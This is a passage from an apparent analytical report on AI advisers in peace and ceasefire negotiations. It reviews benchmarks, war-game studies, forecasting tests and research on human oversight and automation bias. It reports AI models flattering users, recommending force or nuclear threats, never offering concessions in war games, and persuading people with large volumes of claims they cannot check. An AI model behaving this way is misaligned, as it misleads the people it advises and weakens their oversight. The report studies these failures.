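Even with perfect numbers, the calculation would leave out who dies. The 1,000 people saved might be mostly soldiers at the front, while the 30 who die at the closed crossing are civilians with no part in the talks. The calculation would also leave out whether the settlement is just. A deal could end the killing quickly by leaving a million people under an occupier who deports their children, and the formula would count only the deaths. It also wouldn't include whether anyone asked the people who took the risk. Someone who accepts 30 deaths to save 1,000 people might still think the 30 families deserved a warning and have a claim to compensation.

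The formula also compares only using the tool with not using it, and omits the option of using it and checking the result. At 100 deaths a day, delaying the signature by an hour would mean about four more deaths. The delay is justified if the check has more than about a one-in-seven chance of catching an error that would kill 30 people. Often the check would cause no delay, because someone can phone the town while the lawyers are arguing about another clause.

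### Allowing some tasks before others

Negotiators could start by using AI for tasks where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to notice, then allow riskier uses as evidence accumulates. The table shows one possible order.

| Task | How a mistake could cost lives | Condition for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and summary | The summary omits a commander's warning about a road | Someone who can read the original checks the important passages |
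| Generating options | The list leaves out the safest line, and nobody thinks of it | The team writes its own list before reading the model's |
| Forecasting concessions | A delegation holds out for something the other side will never give, and the war goes on | The tool has a record of forecasts that people have compared with events |
| Drafting final terms | An error becomes binding | Specialists and local officials check every clause and map |

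Moore's 2023 article covers much of the same range, from interpreting and briefing papers to "hagglebots", programs that would look for the best available deal. He has since told NPR that AIs might eventually start a negotiation and leave humans to settle "the final pieces". That would keep people in charge of the last and riskiest step, but the AIs' earlier negotiating would already have determined which issues were left to settle.

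AI models can make mistakes on even the easiest tasks. Benjamin Jensen, whose lab at CSIS built the peace agreement simulator, told NPR that when his team asked a model about deterrence in the Arctic, its answer confused deterrence with policing and included speculation about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Anyone would notice that mistake, but a summary that omits a sentence about a road is more dangerous, because people use summaries to avoid reading the original.

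Forecasts may deserve more caution than their place in the table suggests. In the same NPR report, Heumann says AI won't solve the lack of information about closed societies such as North Korea and Russia, and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, says it won't help with an unprecedented crisis. The model may have the least information about the leader whose concessions a negotiator most wants to predict. Bad forecasts are also hard to identify. If a delegation refuses an offer because the model predicts a better one, and the talks then fail, nobody can be sure that the better offer would never have come.

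Final drafts, however, usually get the closest reading, from lawyers on both sides. The risk depends on the harm a mistake could do and the chance that nobody catches it, and the name of the task isn't a reliable guide to either. In the case of the closed crossing, the team member asked only for a suggestion, which sounds like generating options, but the line went into the final text unchanged. A mediator's organisation could address this by applying the strictest condition to any output that reaches the settlement, whatever its original purpose.

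### What a test could look like

McDonald, Sandvik and Jacobsen (2017), in *From Principle to Practice*, warn that humanitarian technology may do more harm than good without methods to gauge success and failure. Researchers can test a new drug by giving it to one group of patients and comparing them with another, but wars are too few and too different for such a trial. If 35% of settlements collapse without the tool, detecting the 3.3-point increase in the example would require more than 3,000 settlements made with the tool and as many without it. This assumes the usual statistical standards of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. The Notre Dame study had 278 agreements.

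If "tested" means proven to lead to lasting peace, no AI adviser will pass in the foreseeable future, and no human mediator has passed either. A more realistic standard is whether the tool does a particular job well enough, and there are several ways to check this before lives depend on it.

One way to test a model is to give it scenarios with known dangers and check whether it detects them. Kryshtal ran 90 multi-turn scenarios on nine model configurations to look for failures such as denying a genocide. For a ceasefire tool, testers could remove a road survey from its documents and check whether the software warns that the survey is missing.

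Testers could also give the model documents from a past war up to a certain date and ask what should happen next. The results would be hard to interpret because the model's training data may include how the war ended. A correct answer about Sierra Leone in 1999, for example, could be recalled from that data rather than reasoned from the documents.

A shadow test evaluates a tool during real talks without exposing civilians to risk from its recommendations. The tool runs alongside the talks, but the negotiators don't see its output. Afterwards, specialists compare its suggestions with what people on the ground knew. The parties would still have to agree to give the tool access to their papers, and a leak could hurt them.

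A tool can pass all of these tests and still be wrong for a particular war. According to Wählisch and Kufus, the UN did a baseline study of whom its digital dialogues could reach before holding them. In Colombia at the end of 2020, for instance, about two-thirds of people in cities had steady internet access, but fewer than a quarter of people in the countryside did. The institute's check of the document collection would serve the same purpose for an AI adviser. It might take a few days, and a mediator can often find that time while the parties are still arguing about the agenda.

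The organisation should also decide in advance what would make it stop using a tool. CMI says it is prepared to discontinue AI that no longer serves peace, but doesn't specify in its principles what evidence would show this. For a tool that draws buffer lines, one missed crossing in a shadow test would be enough reason to stop using it for that task until the institute has found out why the crossing was missed.

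## How good the advice is

Researchers have run several tests of AI advice about war and peace, though apparently none on where to put a buffer zone. The results are hard to compare because the tests measure different things. In some, researchers check whether a model asks for missing facts and warns about risks before it recommends anything. In others, they check its forecasts, such as whether a war will spread or a party will accept a clause. The people who live under a settlement care most about whether it lasts, but no published study seems to have measured that for AI advice.

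An AI adviser can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the invented case, its process was poor because it proposed a line without asking which roads civilians used. But a forecast that both parties would accept the line would have been correct, and the ceasefire could have lasted for years with the crossing closed.

### Asking before advising

Mark Freeman's institute, IFIT, has done the most direct tests of process. For *AI on the Frontline*, Freeman and Bussemaker (2025) took three situations from IFIT's work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. On 26 June 2025, they gave them to the free versions of six chatbots: ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude (Sonnet), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Grok 3, DeepSeek v3 and Mistral's Le Chat. Each chatbot answered each prompt once. Two five-person teams of IFIT researchers then scored the 18 answers independently, and a group of senior IFIT experts discussed the findings.

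The scorers judged anonymised answers on ten dimensions, including due diligence and the disclosure of risks. According to the dataset that IFIT released, a "strong yes" earned 10 points, a "yes" 5, a "no" 0 and a "strong no" −5, so totals could run from −50 to 100. A chatbot with a plain "yes" on every dimension would get 50, which is IFIT's pass mark. IFIT repeated the test with the same scenarios and published the results in August 2026:

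| Chatbot | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 | +22.2 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 | +19.7 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 | +9.4 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 | +10.9 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 | −7.2 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 | +6.9 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 | +10.4 |

No chatbot passed in either year. The lowest scores in 2025 were for checking the user's goals (0.06 out of 10) and the context (0.18), which means the chatbots almost never checked either. They gave advice without asking even basic questions, and often proposed high-risk actions without adequate warnings. If a user asked how to approach a militia, a chatbot might offer a plan without asking whether the militia had already threatened them.

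A chatbot that scores zero on those two dimensions needs 50 points from the other eight, an average of 6.25, which is better than a plain "yes". So part of the failure comes from one habit, answering straight away. A test of first answers gives no credit for a good conversation, in which a real user can supply more facts in the next message. That's a fair objection, but a frightened person may act on the first answer.

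The ranking of the chatbots is less certain than the general finding. Each chatbot gave three answers in 2025, so each total is based on only 30 marks, and lowering one mark by a grade lowers the total by 5/3, or about 1.7 points. If the 2026 test also used one answer per scenario, Gemini's fall from first place to fifth is equivalent to a one-grade drop in four or five of 30 marks. ChatGPT's rise is equivalent to about 13 one-grade changes, so it's harder to attribute to chance.

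### One paragraph of instructions

Two weeks after publishing the first study, IFIT reported in *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025) that a small change to the prompts could fix much of what was wrong with the advice. The researchers added a paragraph to the Syria and Mexico prompts telling the models to follow basic conflict resolution practices before offering advice. They put the new prompts to the same six models and scored the 12 answers on the same scale.

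IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 17.3 points. ChatGPT passed with 59.7 and DeepSeek with 50.3, but the other four still failed. The score for checking the context rose from 0.18 to 4.65, for checking goals from 0.06 to 2.82, and for risks and contingencies from 2.19 to 5.80. These three dimensions account for about 10.8 of the 17.3 points.

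On this scale, one paragraph did more than the following year of product development, which raised the average by 10.4. ChatGPT's unaided score in 2026 was still well below what it had managed with the paragraph in 2025. (The comparison is rough because the follow-up left out the Sudan scenario.)

The obvious weakness is that IFIT drew the paragraph from its own scoring dimensions, so the models were told what would earn higher scores. The result shows that they can follow an instruction to ask about goals, but not whether they would make good use of the answer. IFIT didn't claim that the paragraph had solved the problem.

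Even so, the result weakens a supplier's excuse of ignorance. Since August 2025, any supplier of a conflict tool could have known that models tend to skip the questions and that adding a few sentences helps. Leaving those sentences out is harder to excuse than failing to fix a fault nobody understands. The mediator can also easily paste them in herself, and IFIT recommends that practitioners do this and consult more than one model.

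### No human has taken the test

Freeman and Bussemaker write that the models omit checks that "any human mediator would consider essential". They may well be right, but IFIT's descriptions of its tests give scores only for the chatbots, so there is no human score to compare with 37.1. Experienced mediators might average 80, or they might also lose many marks if they had to answer a stranger's question in a single written reply.

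Without that comparison, the scores support the claim that the chatbots fall short of IFIT's standard, but not that they advise worse than people do, or by how much. Likewise, if a supplier's tool scores 55 next year, the supplier can say it passed, but nobody will know whether it has come close to a competent mediator.

The relevant baseline depends on who is using the tool. A UN mediator could have consulted a ceasefire specialist, and a tool that scores 47 may be a poor substitute for one. A village elder with a phone may have no specialist to call, so for him the baseline is his own judgement and his neighbours' advice. The same tool might improve on these or might just make a bad plan sound professional. IFIT could measure the specialist baseline fairly cheaply by asking a dozen mediators to answer the three prompts and mixing their replies in with the anonymised ones. Somebody would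 have to edit the replies for style, since scorers can often recognise a chatbot's prose.

One recent test used a human standard, though in a different subject. In February 2026, faculty at the US Army War College gave the college's oral comprehensive exam to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and all four passed, according to the college's publication War Room. Officers take the exam after their core classes in a ten-month programme. An article from the college suggests that evaluators should move from static benchmarks to tests designed for a particular field, and that asking the right questions may matter more than giving the right answers.

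An AI model can pass that exam and still fail IFIT's test. The examiner supplies the exam questions, but a mediator's adviser has to notice questions nobody has asked, such as how people get out of the town.

### Which way the advice leans

A good adviser to a mediator shouldn't favour force or either side. CSIS and the data company Scale AI have tested AI models for both biases. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions built from 400 scenarios written by experts. The researchers swapped different countries into the same scenarios, which produced 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void, and the model must advise the state either to accept the border or to send troops into the disputed area in the hope of a better deal.

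GPT-4o and Claude recommended force in fewer than 17% of scenarios, while other models did so in up to 45%, according to the NPR report from KIOS. The models also tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and the United Kingdom than to China and Russia. But these results are for models from 2024, all of which suppliers have since replaced.

A newer benchmark from the same two organisations, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Varying the countries and framings produced 9,514 prompts. The team ran each prompt five times on each model and collected about 380,000 answers.

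In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended a strike in 2% or more of its answers. The rate depended more on which country the model was advising than on the wording of the scenario. Across all models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option changed the rate by at most 8 points.

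The United States got comparatively forceful advice in the older benchmark and the fewest nuclear recommendations in the newer one. The benchmarks measure different things on different models, so this isn't strictly a reversal, but it suggests that nobody can look up a model's slant once and correct for it from then on.

Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences in their 2026 results bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. When the advised state was China, a quarter of the answers they reviewed cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. That view is reasonable for someone advising one government, but a mediator may ask the same tool what each side is likely to do next. If it tends to predict threats from one side and restraint from the other, each answer may be defensible even though together they skew her proposal.

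The part of the 2026 benchmark closest to peacemaking tests whether models advise a state to cooperate with an arms control agreement. GLM's answers were against cooperation in 72% of cases and Gemini's in 69%, while ERNIE's and GPT's favoured it slightly more often than not. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined cooperation more often than five of the other seven. A buyer who picked a model for its restraint in escalation tests would learn little about how often it favours cooperating with agreements.

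The researchers also found a flaw in the multiple-choice format when they added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. On arms control, 14 of 24 answers were "None of the above", and all 14 proposed cooperating only if certain conditions were met. Peace agreements consist mostly of such conditions, for example that one side withdraws if the other releases its prisoners, so a benchmark that offers only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate" leaves out the kind of advice a mediator needs.

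### Asking the same question again

The 2026 benchmark repeated each prompt five times, which may be its most useful feature for mediators. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts overall, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini.

That is less serious than it sounds, because a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44% of the time (0.85⁵). But the disagreement wasn't spread evenly. At least four of the five runs agreed on 67% of prompts, so for the remaining third, the most common answer appeared in at most three runs. Someone who asked one of those questions once had at least a 40% chance of getting a different answer from the most common one. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

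A supplier can reduce this variation by making the model pick the most likely continuation more often, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

The advice may also vary with language. Jensen and colleagues ran every prompt in English, and they cite Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. A delegation working in Arabic or Ukrainian can't assume that results from English prompts apply.

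A mediator should ask an important question several times, in separate conversations, and keep all the answers. If five answers put the buffer line in three different places, the mediator has a reason for caution that a single answer would not have revealed.

### When models play the leaders

Real crises go on for many moves, and models may behave differently when an opponent responds. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The options ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war.

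No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. UNN's *AI chatbots chose nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated war games* reports that no model used any of the eight options for making concessions in any game.

There are reasons to discount this result, which would otherwise alarm anyone who wants a model's help with concessions. The models acted as leaders rather than advisers, and every game ended with a winner, which may have given them little reason to seek a draw, the outcome a ceasefire often resembles. The format clearly matters, since UNN reports that Claude recommended nuclear strikes in 64% of Payne's games, while a slightly newer version never recommended nuclear use in the CSIS benchmark.

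Payne's results on deadlines may apply better to peace negotiations, which are full of deadlines, such as a truce that expires at dawn. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games but won 75% of those with a time limit. UNN reports that the model mostly avoided nuclear escalation without a deadline but steadily raised its threats with one. A supplier that tests its tool only on questions without a deadline could miss how the advice changes as a deadline approaches, when the mediator has the least time to check it.

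Here too, few studies compare models with people. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison with current models.

### Forecasting a war as it happened

Tests on past wars are subject to leakage, the researchers' term for the problem that a model's training data may include how the war ended. Instructing the model to ignore the outcome doesn't reliably help.

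Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided most of the problem by using a war that began after the models' training data ended. They picked 11 moments in the Middle East war between 27 February and 6 March 2026, from the eve of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran to Iran's apology to its neighbours. For each moment, they gave the models only news published before it, with 158 articles for the first and 1,787 for the last. They asked the models for probabilities on 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran might disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

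The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors. They could reason about how an attack on a tanker would affect energy supplies, but did less well with leadership struggles and ambiguous signals. They predicted rapid containment at first and later described a longer war. Their weakness in politics makes them less useful to mediators, who mostly need help in that area.

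The forecasts from 27 February, the day before the American strikes began, show how the advice can go wrong. All the models flagged that strikes might be imminent. When the researchers asked separately whether Washington might prioritise sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave this a higher probability, citing reports from Omani mediators of "significant progress" at talks in Geneva. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a much lower one.

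Mediators often announce progress in the hope of keeping the parties talking. A model that reads the news may treat these announcements as evidence about what will happen. A mediator who consults the model could then receive a forecast that seems independent but reflects her own public optimism.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. A forecast of 70% for diplomacy scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if diplomacy prevails and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. But 42 questions about one war provide weaker evidence than 42 unrelated questions would, because a single event can settle several of them. Two of the questions, for example, were about the closure of Middle Eastern airspace. Some answers also depend on the cut-off date, since Li and colleagues allowed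 at least a week for an event to happen, and it could still happen later. For these reasons, they say their study is not a conventional benchmark, and they concentrate on how the models reasoned.

At each of the 11 moments, Li and colleagues asked for the most likely route to de-escalation and a realistic timetable. This was the question closest to a mediator's work, but they didn't grade the answers because the war was still going on. A forecast of what a party will accept is even harder to check, because the party may refuse a clause it could have tolerated or accept one it doesn't intend to carry out.

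### Helping people agree

Some experiments do show AI helping people prepare for an agreement or find one. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, students spent eight to ten minutes preparing to negotiate with two fictional roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty of them talked to a system built on GPT-4o and 18 to professional human mediators, so this study has the human baseline that IFIT's test lacks.

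On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the humans. The AI was better at working out what the students wanted, with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the humans.

The AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed the students' views in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human rate of 18.9%. Students who talked to the AI rated the issues as slightly more important afterwards (+0.20 on average), while those who talked to a human rated them as less important (−0.36). The AI group seem to have become more entrenched, although the groups were small and the flattery may not have caused it. A commander whose AI repeatedly tells him that his claim to a valley is understandable could likewise arrive at the talks less willing to trade it.

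The researchers then told the system to challenge vague answers and ask what would happen if a roommate saw things differently. With 22 new students, the rate of affirmation fell to 16.8%. The rise in trust was no longer statistically significant, so pushing back may have limited how much trust students gained. As with IFIT's paragraph, a few instructions corrected the fault they were written to correct. The study measured only how prepared students felt, and none of them went on to negotiate.

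In 2024, Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, a system that writes group statements on political questions. Members of a group first wrote down their opinions. A language model then drafted several statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them, so that the system could put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. Participants in Britain tended to prefer its statements to those that human mediators had written.

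Neither result transfers directly to war. The students had no reason to lie about how much they minded the washing-up, which made their preferences much easier to guess. A delegation will hide the lowest terms it would accept, especially from software that the mediator controls. The participants also spoke only for themselves, whereas a rebel commander who likes a compromise still has to persuade his fighters to accept it, and they may kill him for agreeing to it.

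Wording isn't usually the hardest part of a peace settlement. A ceasefire depends on what both sides do after they approve the text, whereas a group statement about a political question is finished once people approve it. When an AI mediator finds a sentence that everyone accepts, that sentence may be vague enough for each side to read in its own way. If the two sides of a front line interpret "withdraw from the road" differently, the shooting can restart.

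The most plausible use lies in between, with people who already want to talk. The peacebuilders in the Israeli-Palestinian dialogues fit that description, and they approved joint statements during a war. A mediator could use such a tool to learn what ordinary people on both sides might tolerate before proposing anything to the parties.

### Does the peace last?

No AI recommendation is publicly known to have reached a signed settlement, so researchers can't yet track how long the resulting peace lasts. They could still do a more modest study, scoring the human advice in well-archived past negotiations on IFIT's ten dimensions and checking whether the better-advised settlements lasted longer.

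If high scores on IFIT's scale turned out to go with lasting peace, the scale would have some value as an early sign of whether a tool's advice leads there. If they didn't, a pass mark would still mean that the tool follows good professional practice, which is roughly what an organisation checks when it hires a human mediator. Until someone tests this, a supplier that calls its AI adviser "proven" should have to say whether it means that the tool asks careful questions, makes correct forecasts or helps produce lasting settlements, and a mediator who relies on the claim should ask which is meant.

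## Whether human negotiators can check the advice

If the mediator in the invented case could have found the closed crossing before she proposed the line, it's fair to hold her fully accountable for missing it. If she had no realistic way of finding it, more of the blame belongs to the people who built or supplied the tool. Both views of accountability therefore depend on which errors a person can catch when reading AI advice.

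Effective oversight takes more than the right to reject advice. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four conditions for it. The overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act, and want to do the job properly. The mediator has the power and presumably the motive, but she may know nothing about the roads, and on the last night of the talks she may not have slept.

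### How checking fails

According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to follow incorrect advice or to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. If a model reviews a 40-page draft and flags six clauses as ambiguous, a lawyer might spoil a sound clause because it was flagged, or read only those six and miss another ambiguous one.

A more accurate tool can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. In an invented example, a tool gets 10 clauses in 100 wrong and a wary reader catches eight, so two mistakes get through. The next version gets only five wrong, but the reader has come to trust it and catches two, so three get through.

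Anchoring is the tendency to rely too much on the first information one receives. Once a buffer line is on the map, the delegations may argue about moving it 300 metres at one hill and never ask whether it should cross the road. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of product reviews, an AI summary had more influence on people who read it before other customers' reviews than on those who read it afterwards. The customers' reviews did not gain influence in this way from being read first. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked writers to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion. Edits were much rarer and smaller than expected, so the researchers dropped their plan to measure the size of the changes and recorded only whether writers had made any. Some writers may have agreed with the paragraph, but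 a delegation that receives a fluent first draft may also change less than it intended to.

Time pressure makes people skip the check. A negotiator who gets a machine translation of a military annex at 3 a.m. may go to bed without comparing it with the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

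The expertise needed to check AI advice can also fade. A junior adviser who always starts from a model's summary may never learn to read a long negotiation record for what a commander avoided saying, and in ten years she may have to check such summaries herself. The evidence for this is thin. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports similar worries about trainee doctors, but mostly from viewpoint and survey papers.

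Negotiators are least likely to notice a model's failure when it leaves out an option. A team that asks how to sequence a prisoner exchange and gets three plans can compare them carefully and still never consider releasing the wounded first. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over Greenland in which five models that played the United States never found the route to a peaceful acquisition. The researchers conclude that the choice of model can determine whether an adviser sees such a route.

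### Tests with military tasks

The largest experiment on automation bias in national security, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, the simple task of deciding whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten more, looking at a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds before answering. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

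People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those in between, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits. If that holds for diplomats, a negotiator who has used a chatbot for six months may be at more risk than a colleague who has never used one. Switching isn't always a mistake, though, since the advice was often right.

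Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked at the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. Of the rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to follow wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. Counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets had also been more accurate during practice (77% against 52%), but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for that.

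This is encouraging for anyone hoping to train mediators, although the researchers can't say which part of the cadets' education helped. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). That is sensible if the description is true, but a description from a supplier's brochure may mislead people who pay attention to evidence.

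Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That would be a serious failure of the opposite kind, but the figure probably overstates the problem because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to reject. The analysis covers 516 rounds, close to the expected total of about 524 rounds with AI advice, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

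People have died both when operators relied too much on automated systems and when they rejected correct information from them. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification, and a habit of leaving it on automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. A mediator who ignores an AI adviser's accurate warning about a crossing has also failed to oversee the adviser.

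The aircraft task resembles mediation only to a limited extent. A mediator usually has hours or days instead of seconds, which should help her. But the aircraft task had a right answer that people could check against a guide on the screen, and a mediator has no such guide to where the buffer line should go.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Doctors are a closer comparison because they are trained professionals who must answer for their decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3%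 to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still cut the experts' success rate by almost half. The radiologists could also see the full image, whereas the mediator had no picture of the missing road. The AI was simulated, and nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong, so the figures don't predict the error rate with a real product.

Studies with real language models are less alarming, though they mostly measure whether the model helped, not whether doctors caught its mistakes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it, so the doctors with access must have missed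 or rejected much of the help it could have provided.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. The gains shrank sharply when the model's output was biased. This is a problem for small delegations, which may have no specialist to notice biased advice.

### When the advice is persuasive

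An AI adviser can also argue for its recommendation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint that first appeared in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with highly skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 online text conversations with an AI or a human, without knowing which. In the first three, the persuader tried to change the person's view on a British policy question, and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

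The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by about 14. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still moved opinion by about 4 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised donations to Save the Children by 6.6 pence out of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

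The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 90 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Wrong claims were about as persuasive as right ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

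Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for a mediator than for a voter, because the effect on a mediator may need to last only one evening, until the parties sign.

Still, these experiments resemble a mediator's work only loosely. The people were strangers to the persuader and had little at stake, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade, whereas a mediator usually asks it to inform. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced negotiators might do better than the persuaders they tested. The AI's advantage was also smaller with people who knew more about an issue (5.4 points against 7.0). The most useful lesson for a mediation team may be to ask for short answers, because a reader can check 12 claims in a short time but probably not 37.

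### What humanitarian negotiators want

The people with the most relevant experience have been more welcoming than these results might suggest. Ma, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, interviewed 13 people who negotiate access for aid in conflict zones, recruited through networks including the ICRC and the UN. Each saw a video of GPT-4 filling in a template for analysing the other side's positions and motives. Some already used ChatGPT in their work.

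The negotiators wanted help with long, disorganised documents, and a devil's advocate that would suggest other plans. One wanted to know what was missing from a file on a counterpart. Another wanted to learn from old negotiations whose lessons their organisation had lost, perhaps by removing the identifying details from each case. A third had seen the danger in this when colleagues offered precedents from "similar" situations that proved unrealistic where the team was working.

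Confidentiality was a major worry, but it eased as negotiators got used to AI. One feared security breaches at first but later felt comfortable pasting in transcripts for summaries, though not security protocols. Another said their organisation's guidance on AI was still vague. Running a model on the organisation's own computers would remove one risk, because the supplier would never receive the text.

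Several worried about bias. One said that developers would need feedback from field teams in places such as Nigeria and Myanmar, because the tool reflected the outlook of its educated, English-speaking makers. This worry has some support. Jensen and colleagues cite a test based on UN Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia.

The interviewees disagreed about how much errors matter. One said, "Even if AI is not right, we can tell that's not right," and valued wrong answers because they forced the team to work out what it thought. Another said that when time was short, an unreliable answer was "better than nothing". But a team that is short of time has less chance to notice that an answer is wrong.

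Ma and colleagues also compared GPT-4's templates with ones that practitioners had filled in for one real case. They converted each text into a list of numbers and used cosine similarity to measure how closely the lists point in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.93 for one template and 0.92 for another, which the researchers took as a sign of accuracy. But two long texts about the same negotiation will usually score high even if one leaves out a sentence about a road, so a high score is weak evidence that a negotiator can safely skip the original documents.

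### The case that experts can catch mistakes

Experts with time and their own knowledge catch errors. The CSIS researchers, for example, rejected the joint defence pact their model proposed and spotted the contradiction in its revised draft. They knew the war well, could compare several drafts, and were not working against the end of a truce.

Official talks add checks that most experiments lack. Each delegation has lawyers who read the other side's drafts with suspicion, and it may have maps and intelligence that the mediator never sees. The people who review a clause on troop withdrawal also have soldiers who would suffer if it were badly worded. Their joint review is therefore a much stronger check than a single radiologist looking at a screen.

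Some evidence also suggests that professionals don't simply copy what a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which patients had used an AI chatbot before the consultation, and did little better than chance. But this result doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a dangerous mistake.

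The argument is convincing for errors that a reader can see in the text. The defence pact was obviously absurd, and a careful reader can catch a contradiction. But the buffer line was plausible on a map, and an expert could not have learned from the draft that the town had only one way out. Even hostile lawyers might have missed the problem, because they look for terms that hurt their own side, and the closed crossing hurt neither army.

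### Procedures that could make oversight real

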